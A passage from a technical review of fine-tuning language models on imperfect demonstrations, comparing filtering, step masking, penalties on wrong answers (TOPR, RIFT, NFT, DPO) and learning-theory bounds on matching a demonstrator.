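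Rejecting correct answers can also hurt the trained model. In one of more than 1,000 experiments on building datasets of reasoning traces, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) filtered the same dataset in two ways, with a language model as judge and with Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares final answers. Math-Verify kept 83,000 examples and the judge kept 114,000. The model trained on the smaller set scored 22.7% on the 2025 AIME, while the other scored 44.0%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having different data, and the exam has only 30 problems. But when the evaluation used a different answer-checking program, the better model's score fell from 44.0% to 31.3%, so these programs clearly differ in which answers they accept.

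### Lucky answers

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts lucky guesses and correct answers reached by bad methods, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets another 20 right by luck. The filtered demonstrations contain no wrong answers, but half of them teach the model to guess.

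Suppose one arm of the two-armed machine is a guess that works half the time and the other is a sound derivation. Filtering makes the derivation more common but doesn't eliminate the guess. Every guess that survives filtering is correct on its training prompt, but when the model guesses on new prompts, it is wrong half the time. The 100% accuracy of q⁺ therefore applies to the recorded answers, and a model that has learned the methods behind them can do worse.

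Some developers also check the reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes sampling four attempts per question and using a language model to reject traces that are incoherent or repetitive, or that take shortcuts. *ReThinker* (2026) describes removing examples whose reasoning contradicts their answer, after a judge has confirmed the answer. Such checks are less common than answer checks partly because, as Jiang and colleagues note, judging every step is difficult or expensive. They also depend on another fallible verifier. STaR is particularly vulnerable to flawed reasoning because, when the model sees the answer in advance, it can write a justification that doesn't lead to it.

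### The shift towards easy prompts

Filtering changes the mix of prompts as well as the answers, because it weights each prompt in proportion to 1 − ε(x), the demonstrator's accuracy on it. If a dataset contains equal numbers of easy and hard demonstrations, and filtering keeps 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, the filtered dataset is about 70% easy.

Filtering can reduce the weight of hard prompts in training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would do no harm, since the best policy for each prompt is q⁺ whatever the prompt's weight. With limited data, the model trains less on the problems that are hardest for it. A developer can correct this by giving the remaining hard demonstrations more weight, or by sampling more answers to hard prompts.

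Neither filtering nor reward weighting helps when all the answers to a prompt are wrong. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 66% with four attempts and 19% with 16. Training on everything keeps these prompts and partial solutions to them.

### Masking the wrong steps

Long solutions offer a compromise between keeping and discarding. Suppose a programming agent, a model that edits files and runs commands, changes the wrong file, sees a test fail, undoes the change and then edits the right file. Ordinary SFT would train it to make the first edit. Removing that edit from the text would leave the agent undoing a change it never made, and rejecting the whole run would lose the recovery. Masking leaves the bad step in the context but removes it from the loss:

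L = −Σ_t w_t · log π(a_t | x, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

Here a_t is the t-th step, and w_t is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other step, so the model learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. The context also includes the commands' output.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, compared these approaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix. They drew training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the steps in the failed runs and marked only 7.1% of them as harmful. The model solved 28.5% of the problems when trained on all the runs, 30.9% when trained on just the successful ones, and 32.2% when trained on the successful runs plus the failed runs with their harmful steps masked.

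The gain of 1.3 points over filtering is small but statistically significant in Slinko and colleagues' analysis. With seven attempts per problem, the gain disappeared, and both models solved 45.8%. The labels were also poor. On 444 human-checked steps, the labelling model identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not. When the researchers masked steps in the successful runs as well, the score fell to 29.4%. Masking therefore seems most useful where many steps are likely to be wrong, because elsewhere the labelling mistakes can do more harm than the errors that masking removes.

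*Searching Videos as Trees* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately generates searches that enter the wrong segment of a long video and then return, and masks the wrong moves. This avoids the labelling problem, since a program inserts the mistakes at known positions.

### Experiments with language models

Slinko and colleagues' filter helped with half as much data, but the runs it rejected were nearly as useful as the ones it accepted. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved 7.0% of the problems before training, and three models trained on only the failed runs averaged 28.5%. Most of the improvement came from what successful and failed runs have in common, such as searching a codebase and using the tools.

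Filtering reduced accuracy in *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to write 445,618 solutions to programming-contest problems, of which 151,251 passed the tests. They trained separate copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full set, on the passing solutions, and on an equal number of failing ones. The model trained on failing solutions scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, than the one trained on passing solutions.

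| Comparison | Everything | Accepted only | Rejected only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues, software problems | 28.5% | 30.9% | 28.5% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 54.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Guha and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 45.0% | 41.9% | not tested |
| Guha and colleagues, 32-billion-parameter model | 62.1% | 64.5% | not tested |
| Guha and colleagues, 16,000 code examples, LiveCodeBench | 38.5% | 36.0% | not tested |

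Ahmad and colleagues compared the two sets and found that the failing solutions belonged to harder problems. The experiment therefore changed the prompts along with the error rate, so it doesn't show that training on wrong code works better than training on right code. A fairer test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems. On CodeContests, a second set of problems, the two models scored almost the same, at 15.5% and 15.3%. The full dataset was also nearly three times as large as either subset, which probably explains part of its lead.

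Guha and colleagues controlled for dataset size in some of their experiments. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied different filters and trained on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The model trained on a random selection averaged 41.6% across tests of mathematics, code and science, while the model trained on answers that a GPT model had approved averaged 40.0%. For code, they asked a small GPT model to write tests and kept the Python solutions that passed. Training on these solutions did no better than training on a random sample of the same size, though the tests may have been faulty. They did not filter the answers in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

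On an earlier dataset, verification lowered their smaller model's average by 3.1 points and raised their larger model's by 2.4. They don't explain the difference. The larger model may have had less to gain from extra examples and been better at copying the errors in them, but Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer errors.

In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the filter mostly prevented damage. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, averaged 0.405 on a group of agent tests before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. GLM-4.6 generated the runs itself and judged them by comparing each piece of code with the version human programmers had written. A strong model that trains on its own failures has less to learn than Slinko and colleagues' student did, because it can already use the tools.

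Filtering can do harm by reducing variety, even when it isn't based on correctness. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports lower scores after filtering a set of 583,000 examples by difficulty or length, and attributes the decline to less diverse answers.

Many of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a filtered model scored 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. A second filtering recipe, tested on hard problems, varied from 42.9% to 37.0%. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller than these variations. The 7.1-point loss reported by Ahmad and colleagues is larger, and so is the performance loss from unfiltered runs in *daVinci-Agency*.

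### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg compared the three approaches on fixed datasets of simulated walking robots. The data was recorded while the controller was still learning, so much of the behaviour was poor. In the scores below, 100 is roughly expert performance. Quality weighting gives more weight to the better runs within the top 10%, and CQL is a reinforcement learning method for fixed data.

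| Robot | All runs | Best 10% | Quality weighting | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 18.1 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 95.0 |
| Walker2d | 26.0 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 45.5 |

Filtering closed most of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning for two of the three robots. On recordings that included expert controllers, training on the best 10% of runs did as well as the reinforcement learning method CQL or slightly better. CQL may have done better on the poorer data because it can combine good parts of different runs, which a filter on whole runs can't do. Filtering failed when good examples were scarce. In a simulated kitchen, training on every run from a set of successes scored 62.5, while training on a filtered set with 5% of the runs scored 28.9. Training first on a larger, partly successful dataset and then on the filtered runs raised the score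 to 45.6, and quality weighting raised it to 58.2.

For language models, Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on the same mathematics questions and with the same binary verifier. Every method generated new answers throughout training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.6% on three tests before training, 52.3% after RAFT, 52.5% after PPO and 56.3% after GRPO. A version of RAFT that corrects for changes in the model between sampling and training reached 56.1%. With a smaller Llama model, the corrected version scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

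The improved RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link this to a rapid loss of variety in RAFT's answers, since training only on successful answers does little to encourage a model to explore alternatives. In their experiments, repeatedly filtering a model's new answers and training on those that passed gave nearly all of the benefit of reinforcement learning. A fixed set of demonstrations doesn't provide new answers, so filtering it once is closer to the first round of RAFT than to the full method.

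## Does it help to train against the wrong demonstrations?

Filtering discards wrong demonstrations. A developer who knows which ones are wrong can also train against them, making the model less likely to give those answers. In experiments on mathematics problems, this usually raised accuracy about two to six percentage points above that of filtered fine-tuning. But the wrong answers in those experiments came from the model itself. A model may already assign a very low probability to another demonstrator's mistakes, and training against improbable answers can lower its accuracy.

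### Why a reward of −1 fails

The obvious method is to keep reward weighting and give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0. In the running example, where only B is wrong, training would then maximise

0.6 · log π(A) + 0.1 · log π(C) − 0.3 · log π(B)

As π(B) approaches 0, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the last term grows without limit. The loss is the negative of this expression, so it has no lower bound. Each halving of π(B) raises the last term by 0.3 · log 2, or about 0.21, whether the probability falls from 40% to 20% or from one in a million to one in two million, although the second change makes no practical difference to accuracy.

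A very inaccurate policy can therefore score better than an accurate one. Suppose one policy gives B a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest between A and C in the ratio 6 to 1. It is right 99.9% of the time and scores 1.78. Another policy gives A and C 1% each, B a probability of one in a billion, and gibberish the remaining 98%. It is right only 2% of the time but scores 2.99.

If each prompt had its own adjustable scores, training could lower B's score indefinitely and still keep A and C likely. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so continuing to lower B's score disturbs other answers. The push on B doesn't fade as B becomes unlikely, because the derivative of log π(B) with respect to B's score is 1 − π(B), which approaches 1 as π(B) approaches 0. For a right answer, the same expression approaches 0 as the answer becomes certain.

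Le Roux and colleagues tried the −1 reward on Llama 3 8B, using the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end of training, most of the model's solutions no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the grading program needed to find the result.

### Where the removed probability goes

Lowering the probability of one wrong answer raises the total probability of the other answers, but the increase may go to another wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 7 × 8 with "48" 55% of the time, "56" 30%, "54" 10% and "63" 5%. One training step against "54", with a learning rate of 1, lowers its score by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and raises every other answer's score by that answer's current probability, so the wrong answer "48" gets the largest increase in score.

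| Answer | Before | After | Before, if "54" is already rare | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48" (wrong) | 55% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| "56" (right) | 30% | 27.9% | 33.3% | 28.2% |
| "54" (wrong, penalised) | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| "63" (wrong) | 5% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

The model becomes less accurate in both cases. When "54" starts with a probability of 0.1%, the step barely changes that probability but lowers the right answer's by 5 percentage points.

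*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that penalising one answer always makes the most likely of the other answers more likely. The paper calls this the squeezing effect and proves that it is stronger the less likely the penalised answer was. If the most likely answer is right, squeezing raises accuracy but makes the model's answers less varied. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

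### Pairing right and wrong answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses wrong answers by pairing each with a better one. Writing y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse, its loss is

−log σ( β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The pressure weakens as the gap between the two terms widens. But the loss depends only on the gap, so it can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as y⁻ falls further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes such falls in the preferred answer's probability to the squeezing effect.

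Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that the choice of pairs matters a lot. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had the trained models write their own solutions. Training on only the correct ones helped as much as doubling the original data. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did not improve on SFT.

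They attribute the failure to the valid steps in wrong solutions, which also become less likely when the whole solution is penalised. To find the step that ruined each solution, they had the model complete it several times after each step and counted how often it reached the right answer. If completions succeed 60% of the time after step 2 and 5% after step 3, step 3 is the one to penalise. DPO with wrong solutions cut off at that step helped as much as having eight times the original data. The method needs many extra completions, which the three more recent methods below avoid.

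### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient algorithm, and it uses answers sampled from the current model π. If the answers come from a different distribution μ, each update needs the weight π(y)/μ(y), called the importance ratio, to recover the gradient of expected reward. The ratio corrects for the difference between the probability of an answer y under μ and under π.

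Importance ratios can be enormous, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A few large ratios can then dominate training. Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), limits the ratio to at most 1 for wrong answers and doesn't use it for right ones. With rewards of 1 and −1, the parameters move along

Σ_right μ(y) · ∇log π(y) − Σ_wrong μ(y) · min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) · ∇log π(y)

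The first sum is ordinary filtered fine-tuning. Using the ratio there as well would slow learning on right answers that the model rarely gives. Apart from a constant, the corresponding loss is

L = −Σ_right μ(y) · log π(y) + Σ_wrong μ(y) · ρ(π(y)/μ(y))

where ρ(u) = u if u is at most 1, and 1 + log u otherwise.

Suppose the training data are the model's own samples and B starts with a probability of 0.3. Its ratio is then 1, so training against it starts at full strength. When π(B) has fallen to 0.03, the ratio is 0.1 and each copy of B in the data has a tenth of its original influence. B's contribution to the loss is π(B), which can't fall below 0. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight must be able to fall to zero, because with any positive minimum the loss again has no lower bound.

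### RIFT

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, short for Reward-Informed Fine-Tuning, remove the logarithm from the loss on wrong answers:

L = −E_right[r · log π(y|x)] − E_wrong[r · π(y|x)]

RIFT justifies the change with the approximation log u ≈ u − 1, which is accurate near u = 1 and poor near 0. The poor fit is useful because the trouble comes from log u falling toward −∞ near 0. RIFT sets r to 1 for right answers and −0.2 for wrong ones, so a wrong answer adds 0.2 · π(y) to the loss, a number between 0 and 0.2. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) · ∇log π(y), so the pressure against a wrong answer shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability. RIFT doesn't require knowing μ or keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

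If π(y) is the probability of the whole solution, as in the formula, the penalty is practically zero from the start for long answers, and RIFT reduces to filtered fine-tuning. For example, a solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of less than one in a billion. TOPR avoids this problem because its ratio starts at 1 however long the answer is. Liu and colleagues explain their choice partly in terms of token probabilities. Applying the penalty to one token at a time would give it a real effect, but would also penalise the valid steps in a wrong solution.

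### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use the wrong answers to work out what the distribution of right answers must be. Their method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, starts by splitting the model that wrote the answers, μ, into a correct and an incorrect part:

μ = (1 − ε) · μ⁺ + ε · μ⁻

The split is the same as the one for the demonstrator, but ε is now the model's own error rate on the prompt, which they estimate from several sampled answers. The aim is to train a policy π to match μ⁺. If π did match it, the incorrect part would have to be

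π⁻ = (μ − (1 − ε) · π) / ε

Training therefore raises the log-probability of the right answers under π and of the wrong answers under π⁻:

L = −Σ_right μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ_wrong μ(y) · log π⁻(y)

π⁻ is defined by a formula containing π, so there is no second network. Making a wrong answer more likely under π⁻ makes it less likely under π.

Suppose μ gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so that ε is 0.3. The correct part μ⁺ gives A 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and C 0.286, and the incorrect part μ⁻ always gives B. For B, the formula is

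π⁻(B) = (0.3 − 0.7 · π(B)) / 0.3

At the start, π(B) is 0.3, so π⁻(B) is also 0.3 and the loss on each B is −log 0.3, or 1.20. When π(B) falls to 0.15, π⁻(B) is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. When π(B) reaches 0, π⁻(B) is 1 and the loss is 0, its minimum.

With unlimited data, the wrong answers alone are enough to find the right distribution. All of them are B, so the best π⁻ always gives B, and solving for π gives

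π = (μ − 0.3 · π⁻) / 0.7

which is 0.714 for A, 0.286 for C and 0 for B. This is exactly the policy that filtering would reach. Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from learning more from limited samples or from how the model changes over repeated rounds.

The formula fails if a wrong answer becomes much more likely during training. In the example, if π(B) rose above 0.43, π⁻(B) would turn negative and its logarithm would be undefined. Chen and colleagues cap the penalty's weight at its starting value and report that much harsher penalties lowered accuracy. They also apply the formula to individual tokens, using the same ε throughout a solution, although the chance of success changes from step to step. The exact result for whole answers is therefore only a guide to how the practical version behaves.

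### Gains over filtering

Chen and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics questions, sampling new answers in every round and using largely the same settings for every method. Liu and colleagues sampled answers only once, eight per problem, for 3,000 MATH problems or 4,000 NuminaMath problems. The table gives average accuracy across six mathematics tests for NFT and seven for RIFT.

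| Method, model and training problems | Before | Filtered | With wrong answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 3.4 |
| NFT, Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6% | 52.8% | 59.2% | 6.4 |
| RIFT, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| RIFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 2.9 |
| RIFT, Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 44.3% | 1.9 |
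| RIFT, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 1.8 |
| RIFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 3.4 |
| RIFT, Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 3.9 |

Filtering out the wrong answers accounts for about 80% of NFT's improvement over the untrained models. Training on the wrong answers as well helped the larger model more than the smaller one. It also kept the model's answers varied, whereas with filtering alone they became more alike as training went on. NFT roughly matched DAPO, a strong reinforcement learning method, which averaged 51.2% with the smaller model and 59.9% with the larger.

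RIFT's gains are harder to interpret because the filtered models used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, filtering lowered average accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it to 44.0%. Too high a learning rate for the filtered model could explain much of that difference. Making the penalty four times as strong lowered RIFT's average only from 37.5% to 37.2%. Liu and colleagues regard this as robustness, but a penalty with almost no effect would give the same result. Filtered fine-tuning at the lower learning rate would settle whether the learning rate explains RIFT's gains.

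Liu and colleagues report their largest gain, 19.1 points, in the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts. This gain looks like a mistake, because all eight figures for the filtered model are identical to those for a different model on a different measure.

Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with filtering on Llama 3 8B. They plot the results and describe the filtered model's performance as substantially lower on both GSM8K and MATH. About a third of the GSM8K solutions were wrong, so the filtered model also had about a third less data in its single pass. Some of TOPR's benefit came from format, since it greatly reduced the number of solutions without a readable answer.

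TOPR worked best when right answers had only 10–20% of the total weight. Le Roux and colleagues then kept one right solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a random selection of solutions. Both figures are for TOPR, so the difference is not a gain over filtering.

The answer keys for these mathematics problems are mostly reliable. Verifier mistakes do more harm when the model trains against rejected answers than when it just discards them. In the earlier example of a verifier with a 30% error rate, about 23% of the rejected answers are correct, and a negative reward would teach the model to avoid them.

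### The model's own wrong answers and other people's

Training against wrong answers is much safer when the model wrote them. As with a constant reward, the average of ∇log π over a model's own answers is zero. Splitting that average into right and wrong answers gives

−Σ_wrong π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ_right π(y) · ∇log π(y)

At the first step, penalising a model's own wrong answers therefore has the same average effect as rewarding its own right ones. In the multiplication example, the model would write "48" in 55% of attempts, so "48" would receive most of the penalties. With a learning rate of 1, the average update raises the score of "56" by 0.21 and lowers the scores of all three wrong answers. As a wrong answer becomes rarer, it appears in fewer new samples and is penalised less often.

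A demonstrator's wrong answers don't come from the model, so penalizing them may miss the mistakes the model usually makes. Suppose the right answer is "56", the demonstrator's only mistake is "54", and the model's most common mistake is "48". Training against "54" makes "48" more likely. Right demonstrations in the same data would make "56" more likely and might outweigh this damage. But the penalty would contribute little to the improvement, because if the model gives "54" only 0.1% of the time, removing it can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

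Solutions from other sources tend to be less probable under the model being trained. Setlur and colleagues found that the original pretrained model assigned lower probability to correct solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini than to those from its own fine-tuned version. The same is probably true of wrong solutions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, links the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", wrong answers the model already separates clearly from the right ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the penalty on rejected answers that are already very improbable.

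TOPR and RIFT already have this protection. If a demonstrator gives a wrong answer 30% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, TOPR multiplies the penalty by 0.001/0.3, or 1/300. A penalty that small does little harm, but the model also learns very little from it, so the result is close to filtered fine-tuning.

TOPR and NFT also require the probability μ(y) of each demonstration, which nobody can calculate for a human demonstrator. Le Roux and colleagues note that data from a different source "poses numerical challenges". NFT estimates the error rate from several answers to the same prompt and skips prompts where the answers are all right or all wrong, so it would skip every prompt in a dataset with one demonstration per prompt. RIFT requires only a label and the model's own probability, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to a fixed dataset.

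Wrong answers from other sources should be most useful when the model is likely to make the same mistakes. Language models often share errors, which suggests that this is common when another model wrote the demonstrations. Even then, the model may assign a high probability to the wrong result but a low probability to the solution's particular wording, and these methods calculate probabilities from the wording.

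Direct evidence on answers from other sources is weaker. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, a collection of replies written by various other models and rated for quality. RIFT averaged 33.2% on three general tests, compared with 31.4% for DPO and 28.0% before training. They did not train a comparison model on only the well-rated replies, so the result doesn't show whether the poorly rated ones helped, and a poorly rated reply isn't necessarily wrong. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of making preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely in DPO, when the training answers don't come from the current model. Making rejected answers less likely had no clear effect on prompts like those in training, but it influenced the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts later in training, which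 may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

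## What can be guaranteed from demonstrations alone?

A developer who has only the demonstrations can't, in general, be sure of training a model that is more accurate than the demonstrator, because training against wrong answers requires knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose every prompt has the same two possible answers, A and B, and the demonstrator gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. The data fit equally well whether only A is right or only B is. More demonstrations give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but they don't favour either hypothesis.

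Let p be the probability that the trained model answers A. If A is right, the model's accuracy is p and the demonstrator's is 0.7, so the model does better only if p is above 0.7. If B is right, the accuracies are 1 − p and 0.3, so p must be below 0.7. The only policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator in both cases is p = 0.7, which is what SFT learns. Always answering A would give 100% accuracy if A is right and 0% if B is right.

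### Assumptions that would favour one answer

One common assumption is that errors are a minority. This implies that A is correct if each prompt has a single right answer, but it isn't enough when several answers can be right. In the earlier dataset with a shared error, three right answers each made up 0.2 of the demonstrations and one wrong answer made up 0.4. The same data would arise if the 0.4 answer and one of the others were right and the remaining two were wrong. Errors are a minority in both cases, at a rate of 0.4.

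The assumption can also be false. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) compares methods for learning control tasks from a mixture of good and poor behaviour. It reports that one earlier method, which assumes most demonstrations are optimal, became less reliable in experiments where at least half were not.

Another assumption is that errors are scattered, which fails when demonstrators make the same mistakes. A third is that the pretrained model already tends towards correct answers, which is probably how the large student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments outperformed their supervisors.

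Several demonstrators may help if they fail in different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies when imperfect demonstrators reveal the rewards under which an unseen, better policy would be optimal, and reports experiments on grid worlds and language models that support its theory. As the example with A and B shows, recovering these rewards requires an assumption about how the demonstrators fall short.

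### Two assumptions about new prompts

Matching the demonstrator is a more modest goal, but it still requires an assumption, because the model will face prompts outside its training data. Joshi and colleagues compare two possible assumptions. The policy-class assumption is that the demonstrator belongs to a known set Π of candidate policies, while the true reward can be anything. The reward-class assumption is that the true reward belongs to a known set R of candidate reward functions, while the demonstrator can be anything. For mathematics problems, the policy-class assumption requires a model of how particular students write their solutions, whereas the reward-class assumption requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

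The number of demonstrations needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, log|Π| or log|R|. A neural network with N 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^{32N} different functions, so the base-2 logarithm is at most 32N.

A small set of reward functions can correspond to an enormous set of policies. Suppose a single reward function accepts ten answers to each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, a demonstrator who is always right could choose uniformly from any nonempty subset of those ten answers. That gives 1,023 possibilities per prompt and about 10³⁰¹ policies in total, without counting non-uniform choices.

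If the demonstrator is always right, a small policy class can be converted into a small reward class. Replacing each candidate policy with its support reward gives at most as many reward functions as there were policies. Joshi and colleagues conclude that, for optimal demonstrators, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class.

### How quickly maximum likelihood matches the demonstrator

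Under the policy-class assumption, maximum likelihood works well. The guarantee uses the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy π and the demonstrator q, averaged over prompts:

D²(π, q) = E_x Σ_y (√π(y|x) − √q(y|x))²

With m demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most

6 · log(2|Π|/δ) / m

where δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

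If the demonstrator is always right, q is 0 for every wrong answer, so each wrong answer contributes π(y|x) to the sum. The model's error rate therefore can't exceed D². For a demonstrator who makes mistakes, the general bound on the loss of accuracy is D, which is much larger than D² when D is small.

For example, with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 105/m. With 10,000 demonstrations, the model is guaranteed to be within 1.1 percentage points of a perfect demonstrator, but only within 10.2 points of an arbitrary one. Reducing each gap to one point would take about 10,500 demonstrations for a perfect demonstrator and 1.05 million for an arbitrary one.

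Mistakes slow learning because their frequency is hard to estimate. A sample from a demonstrator who is never wrong contains no errors, so its error rate matches the demonstrator's exactly. If the demonstrator is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate in a sample of 1,000 demonstrations typically differs from 20% by about 1.3 percentage points.

A more detailed bound covers everything between these cases. Let Δ be the demonstrator's shortfall, the difference between its expected reward and the best possible. If every prompt has a right answer and the reward is binary, Δ is the error rate ε. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss of accuracy is at most

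√(Δ · log|Π| / m) + log|Π| / m

Foster and colleagues prove a sharper version that replaces Δ with the variance of the demonstrator's reward on each prompt, averaged over prompts. For binary reward, this is the average of ε(x) · (1 − ε(x)). A demonstrator with a one in five chance of failing on every prompt has a variance of 0.16. One that always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest has a variance of 0, so the faster rate applies even though it fails just as often overall. A model can therefore learn predictable errors as quickly as it learns right answers. Foster and colleagues also show that no method achieves the faster rate for every demonstrator whose behaviour is random.

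These results require Π to contain the demonstrator. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies the case where it doesn't. In one construction with three possible answers, the student can give only two. The paper proves that any method that learns from a fixed set of N demonstrations can then fall short of perfect accuracy by at least order C · log|Π| / N, where the factor C depends on the demonstrator.

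### Failure on correct demonstrations

Under the reward-class assumption, maximum likelihood can fail even when the demonstrator is perfect. In Joshi and colleagues' earlier example, every demonstration is 0, and there are two candidate reward functions. The true one accepts only 0, and the other accepts both 0 and 1.

Suppose we maximise the likelihood over all policies that give only answers accepted by one of the two functions. A policy with the maximum likelihood answers 0 on the training prompts. It can give either answer on other prompts, because the function that accepts both answers fits all the data and the likelihood doesn't depend on prompts that never appeared. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely prompts, a policy that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 on all others has the maximum likelihood but an accuracy of at most 1%.

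This example is weak evidence against SFT in practice. Some maximum-likelihood policies fail in it, but the policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is always right. A neural network trained on only 0s would almost certainly learn to answer 0.

The problem can remain even if each reward function is allowed just one policy, the one that chooses evenly among all the answers the function accepts. In a second example, where the likelihood has a unique maximum, there is one prompt and the demonstrator always gives the same right answer, y*. A false reward function accepts y* and 99 other answers. The true function accepts y* and 100 others, all different from those 99. The policy for the false function gives y* a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/101 for the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the false function, whose policy is right only 1% of the time, and more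 demonstrations increase that function's lead in likelihood.

The failure occurs here because neither policy can represent a demonstrator who always writes y*. A flexible model would learn to write y*. In both examples, an answer exists that is acceptable under every candidate reward function, and a learner could give that answer without knowing which function is true.

### An algorithm that keeps weights on reward functions

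Joshi and colleagues' algorithm looks for answers that are correct under many plausible reward functions. It processes the demonstrations one at a time. In each round, it sees a prompt, gives its own answer and then sees the demonstrator's, but it is not told whether its own answer was right.

Each reward function starts with a weight of 1. The learner gives the answer with the most support, meaning the largest total weight of functions that accept it. If the demonstrator is always right, the update has three cases:

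- A function that rejects the demonstration gets a weight of 0.
- A function that accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer keeps its weight.
- A function that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer has its weight doubled.

Suppose there are four reward functions, of which r₁ is the true one, and the learner breaks ties alphabetically. In the example below, the learner answers A and the demonstrator answers B in all three rounds.

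| Function | Accepts in round 1 | Weight after | Accepts in round 2 | Weight after | Accepts in round 3 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (true) | B | 2 | A, B | 2 | B | 4 |
| r₂ | A | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| r₃ | A, B | 1 | A | 0 | – | 0 |
| r₄ | A, B | 1 | B | 2 | A | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | | 4 | | 4 |

In round 1, A and B each have a support of 3, so the learner answers A and makes a mistake. The demonstration eliminates r₂ and doubles the weight of r₁. In round 2, both answers again have a support of 3, and A is correct under r₁. The learner doesn't receive this information and doubles the weight of r₄, a false reward function, because r₄ rejects A. In round 3, r₁ and r₄ disagree and have equal weights, so the learner makes a second mistake. After that, only r₁ remains, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

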